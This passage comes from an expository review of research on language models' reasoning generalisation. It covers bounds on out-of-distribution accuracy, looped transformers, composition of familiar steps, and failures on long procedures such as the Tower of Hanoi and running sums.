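P₀ is the probability of success on familiar problems. The exponents a and f count new symbols and new operations, p is 1 if the sequence of operations is new and 0 otherwise, and c measures the complexity of the task. Every ρ is a number between 0 and 1, so each novelty multiplies the probability by a factor below 1. Zhao and colleagues combine the exponents into a weighted total T and derive

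P(correct) ≤ e^(−δ(T − τ)), where τ = ln(P₀) / δ

and δ is a positive constant. The algebra is correct, but the exponential fall is already in the assumption. Any quantity that shrinks by a constant factor at each step falls exponentially, and nothing in the derivation explains why new operations should act on a language model in this way. The formula also requires each novelty to do its damage independently of the others.

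Zhao and colleagues' formula describes a steady decline in performance that begins with any novelty, rather than the collapse they claim occurs beyond a threshold τ. P₀ is a probability, so its logarithm is zero or negative, and so is τ. Since T cannot be negative, every problem with any novelty lies beyond τ.

For length, they propose a bell-shaped curve:

error(L) = ε₀ + (1 − ε₀) × (1 − e^(−(L − L_train)² / 2σ²))

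Here ε₀ is the error at the training length L_train, and σ determines how quickly the error grows on either side of that length. An earlier version of the paper justified this shape with the central limit theorem. That theorem describes how sums of many random quantities are distributed, so it doesn't explain why accuracy would follow a bell curve as strings get longer. In the revised version, σ is a number to fit to the results.

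Such a curve adds little to the measured results. Accuracy was 100% at four letters, the training length, and zero at three and five, so σ would have to be less than about a quarter of a letter. A bell that narrow is just a spike at four letters, and "the model always writes four letters" describes the data equally well.

The general bound with Δ, introduced at the start, also has a gap. Its last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over random examples is likely to be from the true mean. The inequality applies to a model fixed before the examples were drawn, but training fits the model to those examples. Suppose a model memorises its n training problems and gets everything else wrong. Its training loss is zero. If there are far more possible problems than n, its loss on new problems from the same distribution is close to the maximum, B, even though Δ is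 0. For large n, the bound would wrongly imply that this loss is small. The argument works only if the average is taken over problems not used in training.

The experiments are therefore the only support for the imitation view. They show that models can write fluent steps that look correct without learning the intended rule, at least when the training data don't distinguish that rule from simpler ones.

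### A fixed number of layers

The other objection, which would hold even if the training data were perfect, is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. A model with 24 layers has only 24 rounds of computation for each token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must require more rounds than it has.

Researchers often study this with a shuffling task. Five boxes each contain a different item, the question lists a series of swaps, and the model has to say where everything ends up. The obvious method is to carry out the swaps in order. A quicker one is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes nine rounds for 512 swaps, so 24 layers might be enough in principle. But the number of rounds still grows with length, and models trained on short lists don't seem to find a method that works on long ones.

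Looped models avoid the limit by running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, built one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters and 24 layers. The first eight layers process the question, the middle eight run once for every swap, and the last eight produce the answer. A question with 32 swaps passes through 8 + 32 × 8 + 8 = 272 layers, and one with 512 swaps passes through 4,112, while the number of weights stays almost the same.

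PAR stands for Progress-Aligned Recurrence, because Wang and colleagues train the k-th pass to give the arrangement of the boxes after k swaps. They also rescale the numbers that go from one pass to the next to keep them the size they were after the first pass. Otherwise, small changes in size would build up over hundreds of passes.

The training lists had at most 32 moves, each either a swap or an instruction to leave everything in place. An answer counted as correct only if all five boxes were right. Five items can be arranged in 120 ways, so guessing would score about 0.8%. Over six training runs, PAR averaged 99.5% at 256 moves and 95.5% at 512. RLT, another looped design, scored 97.3% and 55.7% at the same lengths.

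To test which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained versions of the model on at most 16 moves and asked about a single box after 256 moves, where guessing would score 20%. The full method scored 99% to 100% in three runs. Accuracy was 20% without the rescaling, and 21% when every pass had to predict the final answer instead of the current state. When rescaling was kept but only the last pass had to predict the final answer, three runs scored 26%, 19% and 36%.

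So extra computation was not enough by itself. The model also needed to learn what each pass should achieve, and it learned this from a record of every intermediate state. That record is a demonstration in small steps, even though the steps never appear as text. The experiment therefore supports detailed teaching as much as it supports changing the network, although it is usually treated as evidence for the latter.

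Wang and colleagues can partly do without these records. The first ten moves of a longer list are themselves a complete problem, so the model's own answer to that shorter problem can serve as the target for the tenth pass. A model trained this way on up to 16 moves, with no intermediate labels, scored 85% at 256 moves. The method works only for tasks where cutting a problem short gives another valid problem.

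### Could the other models write their steps?

A comparison between looped and ordinary models is fair to demonstrations only if the ordinary models may write out their steps, since every written token adds another pass through all the layers. Most of the ordinary models in these experiments could not write out steps. Wang and colleagues compared PAR with a version of Qwen that ran its layers once and with one that had 48 separate layers. After training on up to 16 moves, both versions were near chance on the single-box question at 64 moves. These results confirm that a fixed number of layers is a handicap when a model has to answer directly, which people who recommend written steps would accept.

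On the task where looping succeeded, Wang and colleagues also tested step-by-step demonstrations by fine-tuning the same Qwen model to write out the arrangement after every move. The model was perfect at 32 moves, the longest length in training, but scored 35.6% at 64, 3.1% at 128 and 0.8% at both 256 and 512.

A lack of computation can't explain why the written version did worse than the looped model. If each of the five items per move takes one token, the working for 512 moves has at least 2,560 tokens. Each token goes through 24 layers, so the written version had more than 61,000 layers in sequence, about fifteen times as many as the looped model.

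A more likely cause is the locating problem that Qian and colleagues described. Wang and colleagues say only that the written steps record every state. If the steps don't repeat the moves, the model has to find the 300th move in a long list of similar ones before it can write the 300th state. The single-box results also suggest that something other than the shuffling went wrong. In that test, the model with written steps scored 12% at 32 moves, 4% at 64 and zero at 128. A model that tracked the boxes wrongly but still named an item would be right about a fifth of the time. Scores this far below chance suggest that the model often failed to produce a usable answer, perhaps because it did not stop at the right point.

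Positions caused problems for looped models too. Some versions that learned without intermediate labels did well at 256 moves but fell to chance at 512. Wang and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the position numbers in training by a random factor of up to eight, so that short lists contained position numbers that normally occur only in long ones. Accuracy at 512 moves then rose to as much as 99.7%. The same change did not help ordinary models that wrote no steps, and they report no test of it on the model that wrote its steps. So we don't know how much of the gap between the looped models and the model that wrote its steps would remain if each were tested on position numbers it had seen in training.

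The looped model also had to be trained to stop, because it gives the right answer after the right number of passes but loses it after a few more. In the main tests, Wang and colleagues set the number of passes themselves. They then trained the model to predict after each pass whether it had finished, and accepted that it had when at least six of eight consecutive passes agreed. Accuracy at 512 moves was 92.9%, compared with 93.2% when the same models were given the number of moves.

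### How far looping carries

Looping gives much smaller gains when the model learns only from final answers. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained small models from scratch on a similar task with 2 to 10 swaps. The models wrote no steps and saw no intermediate states. A looped model with a single repeated layer got 90.6% of problems with 11 to 19 swaps completely right, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary model with seven layers. At 20 to 40 swaps, the single-layer looped model scored 4.6%, a larger looped model scored 35.1%, and an ordinary model with twelve layers scored zero. At 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped models scored close to chance.

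These results also depended on how Jung and colleagues wrote the swaps, because each repetition of the loop has to find and read the next one. The successful models received each swap as one special token. When a swap was a short sentence of several tokens, such as "Entity 0 and Entity 3 swapped balls", the looped model could learn the training lengths only with ordinary position information, and with it solved 0.3% of problems with 11 to 19 swaps. Adding position information also lowered the accuracy of the model with special tokens, from 90.6% to 18.0%.

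PAR can handle ordinary sentences to some extent. A version trained on up to 16 swaps described in words scored 94% to 96% on 32 swaps and 79% on 64, compared with 17% for guessing. PAR was less reliable in larger models. With a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best of three runs was perfect at 256 moves, but the average was only 57.8%. With the seven-billion-parameter version, the average was 80.7%. Only some runs learned a procedure that carried over to longer sequences, even though the training data contained every intermediate state.

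Looping also needs a task with a natural sequence of states. Wang and colleagues tested PAR on deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. A common method explores many routes at once, so there is no single state for each pass to predict. After training on routes of up to five links, none of their versions kept its accuracy much beyond 15 links, and PAR did worse than a version without rescaling.

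## Do familiar steps combine into unfamiliar tasks?

People who recommend step-by-step demonstrations assume that a model that has learned each step can also carry out the steps in a new order or in greater number. Zhao and colleagues' models had practised both letter operations but got only 0.01% of the answers right on a new pairing of them. Other researchers have since reported high scores on combinations their models had never practised, which is possible if the steps meet certain conditions.

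### The first step to go wrong

Suppose a task takes nine steps, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time when the working before it is correct. If the working contains a mistake, one step must have been the first to go wrong. Until then the model was in exactly the situation that a flawless solution would have produced, so the chance that this particular step fails first is at most 1%. Only one step can be the first to fail, so the chance that any step fails is at most nine times 1%, or 9%. In general, if e₁ to e_T are the error rates of the T steps, each measured from correct working,

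P(wrong answer) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

This limit holds even if errors are not independent, and it doesn't require the task as a whole to be familiar. How the model behaves after a mistake doesn't matter, because the sum already counts that attempt as a failure. If errors are independent and each of the T steps has the same error rate e, the chance of making no mistakes is (1 − e)^T. For nine steps at 99% accuracy, that chance is 91.4%, so the failure rate is 8.6%, just under the limit of 9%.

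Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, turn this argument into a theorem about training loss. They consider a model that has seen examples of every kind of step but never the complete task. R₁ to R_T are its expected losses on the steps, k is the number of tokens in a step, and B is the largest possible loss. Their Theorem 1 is

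expected loss on the final answer ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

The factor in front converts losses into error rates. The model always writes the most probable token, so when it writes a wrong one, it gave the right token a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token, the negative logarithm of this probability, is then at least log 2, and the average loss over the k tokens of the step is at least (log 2)/k. A step's error rate is therefore at most k/log 2 times its expected loss, and the penalty for a failed attempt is at most B.

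Liang and colleagues emphasise that this factor doesn't grow with the number of steps, but it is large. Because the loss can never exceed B, the theorem is informative only if the step losses add up to less than (log 2)/k. With 20 tokens per step, that limit is about 0.035. Divided among nine steps, it is about 0.004 per step, which means giving the right token a probability of about 99.6% on average. In practice, the sum of error rates is the more useful guide.

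Researchers also have to estimate the step losses from a limited number of examples. Liang and colleagues show that, with T steps and n examples of each, this uncertainty adds a term to the bound that grows in proportion to √(T/n), because a single model learns from the examples of all the steps. Four times as many steps would therefore double this term. The bound still adds up the losses from every step.

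If the steps in the task differ from those in training, the bound needs an extra term for each step. This term is the largest difference, across all models that training could select, between a model's expected loss on the training version of the step and on the task version. It is at most 2BΔ, where Δ is the distance measure that Zhao and colleagues apply to whole problems. Δ can be 1 for a new kind of problem and still be close to 0 for each of its steps, so the two theories are compatible. The disagreement is about whether a step is still familiar within a longer task.

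### Five operations on Greek letters

Liang and colleagues tested this with Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of Greek letters. "Reverse" writes the string backwards, "Rotate" moves the first symbol to the end, and "Substitute" swaps symbols in fixed pairs, such as α with β and γ with δ. "Duplicate" writes every symbol twice, and "Deduplicate" removes consecutive repeats. For αβγ with the list Duplicate, Reverse, Substitute, the model should write ααββγγ, then γγββαα, then δδααββ. After each step it also writes the operations that remain.

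They fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-4B on three sets of examples. One contained 5,000 single steps, another 1,666 chains of three steps, and the third a mix of three-step and five-step chains. Each set had about 5,000 steps in total, so the amount of practice per step was about the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems of each length, averaged over three training runs.

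| Training examples | Steps written out? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single steps | yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| three-step chains | yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| three- and five-step chains | yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| single steps | no | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| three-step chains | no | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| three- and five-step chains | no | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

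There are 5⁹, or almost two million, possible lists of nine operations, and none of the models had trained on any of them. Models without written steps solved almost none of the problems at this length, while the best model with written steps solved nine in ten.

The three-step model had one worked example in its prompt. Without the example, its accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 88.9% to 82.5%. If the single-step model also had an example in its prompt, that may have shown it to continue after the first step, which it had not been taught in fine-tuning.

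Longer chains of familiar operations are only mildly novel, though. Five operations can form only 125 different three-step chains, so 1,666 random chains would include each one about 13 times. The three-step model's training data therefore probably included every operation following every other.

A harder test left one operation out of every training chain. The model saw that operation only in single-step examples, which made up 4,000 of the 5,000 training problems. The rest were chains of three or five steps that used the other four operations. On nine-step problems, the model scored 87.1% when the omitted operation was Reverse, 80.1% for Rotate, 76.7% for Deduplicate, 70.7% for Substitute and 66.7% for Duplicate. If the operations in the test problems were chosen at random, only about 13% of the nine-step problems would not use the omitted operation, so a model that failed whenever it came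 up would have scored no more than that. The model could therefore use an operation in a chain after practising it only alone, which is the best evidence so far that familiar steps can combine into unfamiliar tasks.

Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.2% with written steps and 19.4% without. The score hardly changed when the training problems differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. But the training problems came from a collection closely related to GSM8K, so this is weaker evidence about whether models can combine familiar steps in new ways.

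### Steps become less reliable in longer chains

The single-step model's scores fell faster than a constant error rate would produce. It solved 91.8% of the three-step problems, which implies 97.2% accuracy per step if errors are independent. At that rate it should have solved about 77% of the nine-step problems (0.918³), but it solved 22.3%, which implies only 84.6% accuracy per step. The model trained on three-step chains declined less. Its implied accuracy per step fell from 99.8% at three steps to 97.5% at nine, and it solved 79% of the nine-step problems, compared with the 98% expected at a constant rate.

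Differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the low score. They would mean that errors are not independent, but this would raise the predicted score. Suppose that per-step accuracy is 100% on half of the problems and lower on the other half. The model still solves the easy half at any length, so overall accuracy falls more slowly than the formula predicts. The steps must therefore have become less reliable, which the theorem allows for only through its extra term for unfamiliar steps.

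Steps do change in several ways as the chain grows. In single-step training, the list of operations always had one entry, but at the start of a nine-step problem, the model has to pick the first of nine operations and copy the other eight. Each Duplicate also doubles the string, so three of them turn five symbols into forty. Duplicate was the most damaging operation to leave out of the chains. Finally, later steps come after a longer stretch of working, so even a familiar instruction like "Reverse this string" appears in an unfamiliar context.

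One comparison suggests that practice in chaining steps matters more than practice in the steps themselves. Liang and colleagues also trained a model on only a tenth of the three-step chains (about 167 chains, or 500 steps). It did as well on three-step problems as the model trained on 5,000 single steps (91.9% against 91.8%), and better on seven-step problems (58.7% against 36.3%).

We can't tell from the final scores which change caused the errors. If long lists are the cause, the model should already be unreliable on the first step of a nine-step problem. If long strings are the cause, errors should appear after Duplicate. If long working is the cause, errors should increase towards the end even when the string stays short. Researchers could separate these causes by giving the model correct working up to a chosen point and measuring its accuracy on the next step alone.

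### Writing down the whole state

The theorem assumes that the model can work out the next step from what it has in front of it. To test how much this matters, Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the input string from each written step. The model still wrote the current operation and its result, but now had to go back to the original question and work out which operation came next. They trained these models on chains of up to five steps, with one operation left out of the chains as before:

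| Steps in the problem | Full state written | Partial state written |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| 7 | 85.4% | 67.6% |

The partial record worked nearly as well as the full state up to the longest training length, but much worse beyond it. To find the seventh operation, the model has to match its progress against the list in the question, which is the locating problem again. Crossing off finished operations removes this difficulty, because the next one is always at the front. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with Substitute left out of the chains, the seven-step scores without the full state had a standard deviation of 20 points across three runs.

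Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. They varied how often the model wrote down its state, which is the equation produced by the latest operation. For example, after "subtract 10 from both sides", the state is −4(2x + 13) = −132. The model solved 97.3% of the test problems when it wrote the new equation after every operation. When it listed the operations without writing any new equations, it solved 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% solved by a model that gave only the answer.

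Writing more text does not explain this difference. Nadgir and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to answer questions about where the people in a story believe an object is. Restating every event along with the resulting state gave 86.6% accuracy, with a median of 852 tokens. Restating the events with only the changes they caused, and not the full state, gave 43.8% with 648 tokens. This was worse than picking out just the relevant sentences, which gave 69.4% with 38 tokens.

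Nadgir and colleagues explain the benefit by counting the possible steps. Suppose the next token depends only on the last c tokens. Each piece of working is then a path through a network whose points are strings of c tokens and whose links are the possible next tokens. A model that has learned every link can follow paths it has never seen. They prove that, for a network with E links, an average of at most E/ε random examples is enough to include every link of all but a fraction ε of the paths. With 1,000 links, at most 20,000 examples would be needed on average for 95% of the paths, even if there were billions of paths. As in the theorem about records of Turing machines, the required number of examples depends on how many different steps there are, not on how many tasks they can form.

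Familiar steps help a model only if it can recognise them in the text. Nadgir and colleagues took sequences generated by simple rules and recoded the symbols differently in each block. The underlying rules stayed the same, but a transformer needed about as many examples as if each block had its own rules. It had learned the visible transitions rather than the simpler rules behind them. A step that is familiar to a person may therefore be new to a model if it is written differently.

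A drawback of writing the state is that a mistake in one state passes into the next. Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. Such a step doesn't change the solution, but the model has to undo it. With a 20% chance of replacement at each operation, the model that wrote every state got 333 answers right, about 88 of them after at least one replacement. The model that wrote no states got 473 right, about 309 of them after at least one replacement.

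The second model was more robust because its answers depended less on the steps it wrote. Even without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps. The model that wrote every state almost never got the right answer from wrong steps, and when the researchers inserted an equation from another problem, it tended to solve that equation instead. This is how a model should behave if it is carrying out the steps, but it also means that almost every mistake leads to a wrong answer, so the model's failure rate is close to the sum of its step error rates.

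Length still mattered even with the full state written out. Accuracy on equations stayed mostly stable up to 12 operations, the length of the longest training problems, and then fell significantly. An equation that takes 15 operations to solve is longer than any in training, so the first states the model writes are unfamiliar, though later ones should become familiar as it simplifies the equation. Writing the full state means the model doesn't need to look back at earlier steps, but it doesn't help if the state itself is too large.

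Existing models also seem to rely mainly on the most recent part of their reasoning text. When Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B to the question and the last 70 tokens it had written, it kept about 75% of its usual accuracy on GSM8K problems, even though its correct solutions were around 1,000 tokens long. When the 70 tokens were instead chosen at random from its earlier text, it solved none of the problems. On harder science questions, it needed the last 900 tokens to keep the same share of its accuracy. Nobody had told the model to write down a complete state, so ordinary reasoning text seems to contain much of the information needed for the next step.

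### A new task made of practised ones

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extend the argument to examples in a prompt. They treat pretraining as a collection of tasks, and assume that the examples help the model work out which task the user wants. If the task isn't in the collection, its probability is zero, and no number of examples can raise it. But a plan may split the task into K steps that are in the collection. With N demonstrations of the plan, their bound on the error is

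error ≤ (β₁e^(−α₁N) + ε₁) + … + (β_K e^(−α_K N) + ε_K)

Here α measures how clearly each demonstration distinguishes the intended step from other familiar tasks, and β covers difficulties that don't depend on the number of demonstrations. The last term, ε, is the gap between the real model and an ideal statistical reasoner. More demonstrations reduce only the first part of each bracket, so one step that the model does badly can still make the whole plan fail.

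Tong and colleagues tested whether models can combine familiar steps into an unfamiliar task, using arithmetic modulo 17, in which numbers start again from 0 after 16. They trained five transformers on the operations x + 1, 2x and x − 3, then asked them for 2x − 1, which none had practised. Applying the three operations in order gives 2(x + 1) − 3, which is 2x − 1. Another three-step plan, x + 2, then 2x − 2, then x − 3, also gives 2x − 1, but its first two steps were new to the models.

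With 64 demonstrations, the familiar plan had an error rate of 0.8%, down from 45.6% with one. The plan with unfamiliar steps was wrong about 90% of the time, and direct answers were wrong 96% of the time however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Both plans had three steps and were mathematically correct, so writing three steps was not enough on its own. The error rate for direct answers is higher than the 94% expected from random guessing, and is about what one would expect if the models answered with one of their three practised operations, which agree with 2x − 1 for at most one of the 17 numbers.

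The experiment's results also fit the sum-of-errors bound. With four demonstrations, the error rates of the three familiar steps added up to 7.36%, and the plan failed 7.25% of the time. With 64 demonstrations, the sum was 0.785% and the failure rate was 0.783%. When errors are rare, two seldom occur in the same attempt, so the sum nearly equals the failure rate.

Tong and colleagues found a similar result with a larger model, Llama3.2-3B, which they fine-tuned on six-digit addition and tested on seven-digit addition. One plan splits off the last digits, adds the remaining six-digit numbers, multiplies by ten and combines the results. The model had 10,000 training examples for each of these operations, and it did better with this plan than when it answered directly. Another plan required seven-digit additions along the way, and the model did worse with it than with no plan. The extra training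 makes this comparison harder to interpret than the one with modular arithmetic.

The theory makes two generous assumptions. It assumes the plan is given, and its main bound also assumes that a program starts a fresh prompt for each step, containing only the current value and demonstrations of that step. The text before a step therefore never grows, which removes one likely reason the Atom-Task model became less reliable. Tong and colleagues add a correction for a model that keeps all its earlier working in the prompt, but the modular experiment had only three steps, too few to show how large the correction would become in a long task.

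### How 0.01% and 87% can both be right

In both sets of experiments, a model was trained on an operation and then had to use it in a new combination. With Reverse left out of the chains, Qwen3-4B solved 87.1% of nine-step problems, and after fine-tuning on single steps alone it solved 91.8% of three-step problems. The small models that Zhao and colleagues trained only on one-step problems failed at two steps. One obvious difference is pretraining. Zhao and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Qwen3-4B's pretraining data presumably included numbered lists, instructions and finished procedures, which may have taught it to work through a list of operations.

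But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned still mostly failed on new combinations. One of them, Qwen3-14B, is from the same family as Qwen3-4B, the model in Atom-Task, and is more than three times as large. The amount of fine-tuning may matter. Qwen3-14B was trained on about three million examples, while Qwen3-4B went through at most 5,000 examples three times. Liang and colleagues also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Long training on uniform problems may have replaced a general tendency to follow instructions with a narrower one.

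The variety of the chains is another difference, and probably an important one. The letter problems didn't rule out shortcuts such as "after a move, rotate", but in Atom-Task each of the four operations in the chains can follow any of the others, so no such rule works consistently. The chains also had one, three or five steps, so a model can't succeed by always writing the same number of steps. The share of missing pairs can't explain the difference, because leaving out one of five operations removes 9 of the 25 possible pairs, or 36%, while Zhao and colleagues left out only a quarter. Whether the remaining examples contradict the shortcuts matters more. Examples of the missing operation on its own also show that the model should carry out whatever operations are listed.

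Writing out the state is the least likely explanation for the difference, although it clearly helps with longer chains. The letter models also wrote out their state, and on new combinations they could write it correctly and still carry out the wrong operation. A written state gives a model the information it needs, but the model must also have learned to use it.

Researchers could distinguish between these factors by changing one at a time. They could take letter operations like those of Zhao and colleagues, leave one pairing out of training, and increase the number of operations from two to twenty while keeping the written format and total number of steps the same. They would train some models from scratch and fine-tune others from a pretrained model, for both short and long periods. If variety is decisive, accuracy on the missing pairing should rise with the number of operations, even in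 the models trained from scratch. If pretraining is decisive, only the pretrained models should improve, and if long training destroys the ability, they should lose it as training continues. The imitation view would gain much more support if all the models still failed with twenty operations.

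## Do long procedures stay correct?

A model that solves nine-step problems may still be useless for a procedure with hundreds of steps. If every step has the same independent chance of success, a model needs 99.65% accuracy per step to have an even chance of completing 196 steps without an error. At 99% it would succeed only 14% of the time, and at 95% about once in 23,000 attempts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumption to calculate how far a model can get. If its accuracy per step is p, the number of steps H that it completes with probability s is

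H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the number rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. Two models that look almost equally good on a short test may therefore differ by a factor of ten or more in the length of procedure they can finish. These figures hold only if the last step is as reliable as the first, so long procedures may be less attainable than they suggest.

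A single score also doesn't show why a model failed. The model can get a step wrong, for instance by adding two numbers incorrectly. It can lose track of the state, and then apply a correct operation to the wrong number or skip a step. Or it can fail to finish, because the working exceeds the output limit or because the model stops writing too soon. More practice with individual steps would help with addition errors, but not with an output limit.

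### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested language models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in extended reasoning mode, solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time. The accuracy of the reasoning models, which also included DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

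Shojaee and colleagues then put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same problem size. They conclude that the models have trouble following a procedure as well as finding one.

The algorithm in the prompt is recursive, which makes it harder to follow than it looks. To move eight disks, the solver moves the top seven to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the seven on top of it. Moving seven disks means moving six first, and so on. A model that follows this literally has to keep track of unfinished instructions up to eight levels deep. The prompt does not show how to write them down, and the required answer lists only the moves, not the position after each one. The models therefore had a description of the algorithm and a solved three-disk puzzle, but no demonstration of how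 to carry out the algorithm.

The shortest solution also follows a simpler rule. Every other move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves that disk where it is. A solver who knows this direction, the current position and which disk moved last doesn't need to keep a list of unfinished instructions. The failure with the recursive version doesn't show whether the models could have followed this rule.

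Critics also suggested that supplying the algorithm added nothing because the models already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied is a search that tries every legal move and goes back when it gets stuck. It doesn't specify the next move, so following it takes about as much work as solving the puzzle without help.

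Other objections were about the length of the answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that in preliminary tests, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, did very well on 15 disks when they could answer with a short program that prints the moves. These results suggest that the models knew the rule, but they don't show that the models could follow it themselves, because a computer would run the program.

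The objection that models run out of room to write their answers is right for the largest puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, so the original experiment's limit of 64,000 tokens would leave fewer than two tokens for each move, which contains three numbers. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed puzzles with more than 12 disks. At eight disks, however, the limit allows about 250 tokens per move, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, too early for lack of room to explain it. The models also began to write less once the puzzles became too hard, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

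*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat has three seats, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, which Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues also found in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026). Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The correction doesn't change the overall findings much, because the models were already failing at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves.

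A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results. If half the attempts at eight disks contain a mistake by about move 45, the error rate is around 1.5% per move, and a model with that rate would solve only about 60% of five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Moves seem to become less reliable as the puzzle gets larger, even early in the solution.

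Random token choice also doesn't explain most of the mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles when it chose tokens randomly, but failed at that size when it always wrote the most probable token. In many cases, the most probable continuation must have been wrong. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of the limits of current models.

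### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that separates executing a plan from finding one. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. The model has the plan and all the facts it needs, and a single step is easy.

All but the smallest models tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet when Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had to answer without writing any working, its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The researchers also measured accuracy turn by turn, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was wrong. This accuracy fell too, so the models were getting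 worse at individual updates as well as carrying earlier mistakes forward.

Sinha and colleagues tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers by replacing its earlier answers with invented ones and controlling how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is the likely continuation.

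Larger models were affected at least as much, but models that reason before answering were affected less. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards success at a task instead of likely continuations. Another is that their earlier reasoning is removed from the text before each new turn. Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns also helped. Telling models to check their earlier answers was less successful, because the checks used up space and contained mistakes of their own.

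Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one go. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its score would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

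That is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't follow a long procedure by themselves. The task is unusually flexible, though, because a model can add numbers in any order and grouping. Sinha and colleagues also tested products of small matrices, where order matters. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped substantially.

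### Missing answers and skipped steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on procedures whose steps depend on earlier results. Each procedure gives two numbers and a list of instructions such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and the model has to return the last value. The models had between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters and included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, but no commercial frontier model. Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

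This decline is much slower than a constant error rate would produce. An accuracy of 63% over five steps implies about 91% per step, and at that rate hardly any 95-step procedures would be correct. A mix of easy and hard cases probably explains the difference, since models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

Longer procedures led to missing answers as well as wrong calculations. Between five and 95 steps, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points on average, which could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy. Many outputs also contained fewer steps than the procedure. For the small thinking model Qwen3-4B, the share with the right number of steps fell by 54 points, almost entirely because it wrote too few. A program counted steps by looking for the word "Step" and a number, so it would have missed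 any that a model carried out without this label. But missing labels and missing answers became more common together, which suggests that models often did not finish.

Losing track of intermediate results also contributed to the errors. When an instruction could refer to any of the last seven results instead of only the latest, average accuracy fell by about 24 points. The arithmetic was no harder, but the model had to find the right value among several similar ones, which is the locating problem from the earlier experiments. After a wrong answer, models also rarely gave a correct one later in the same output.

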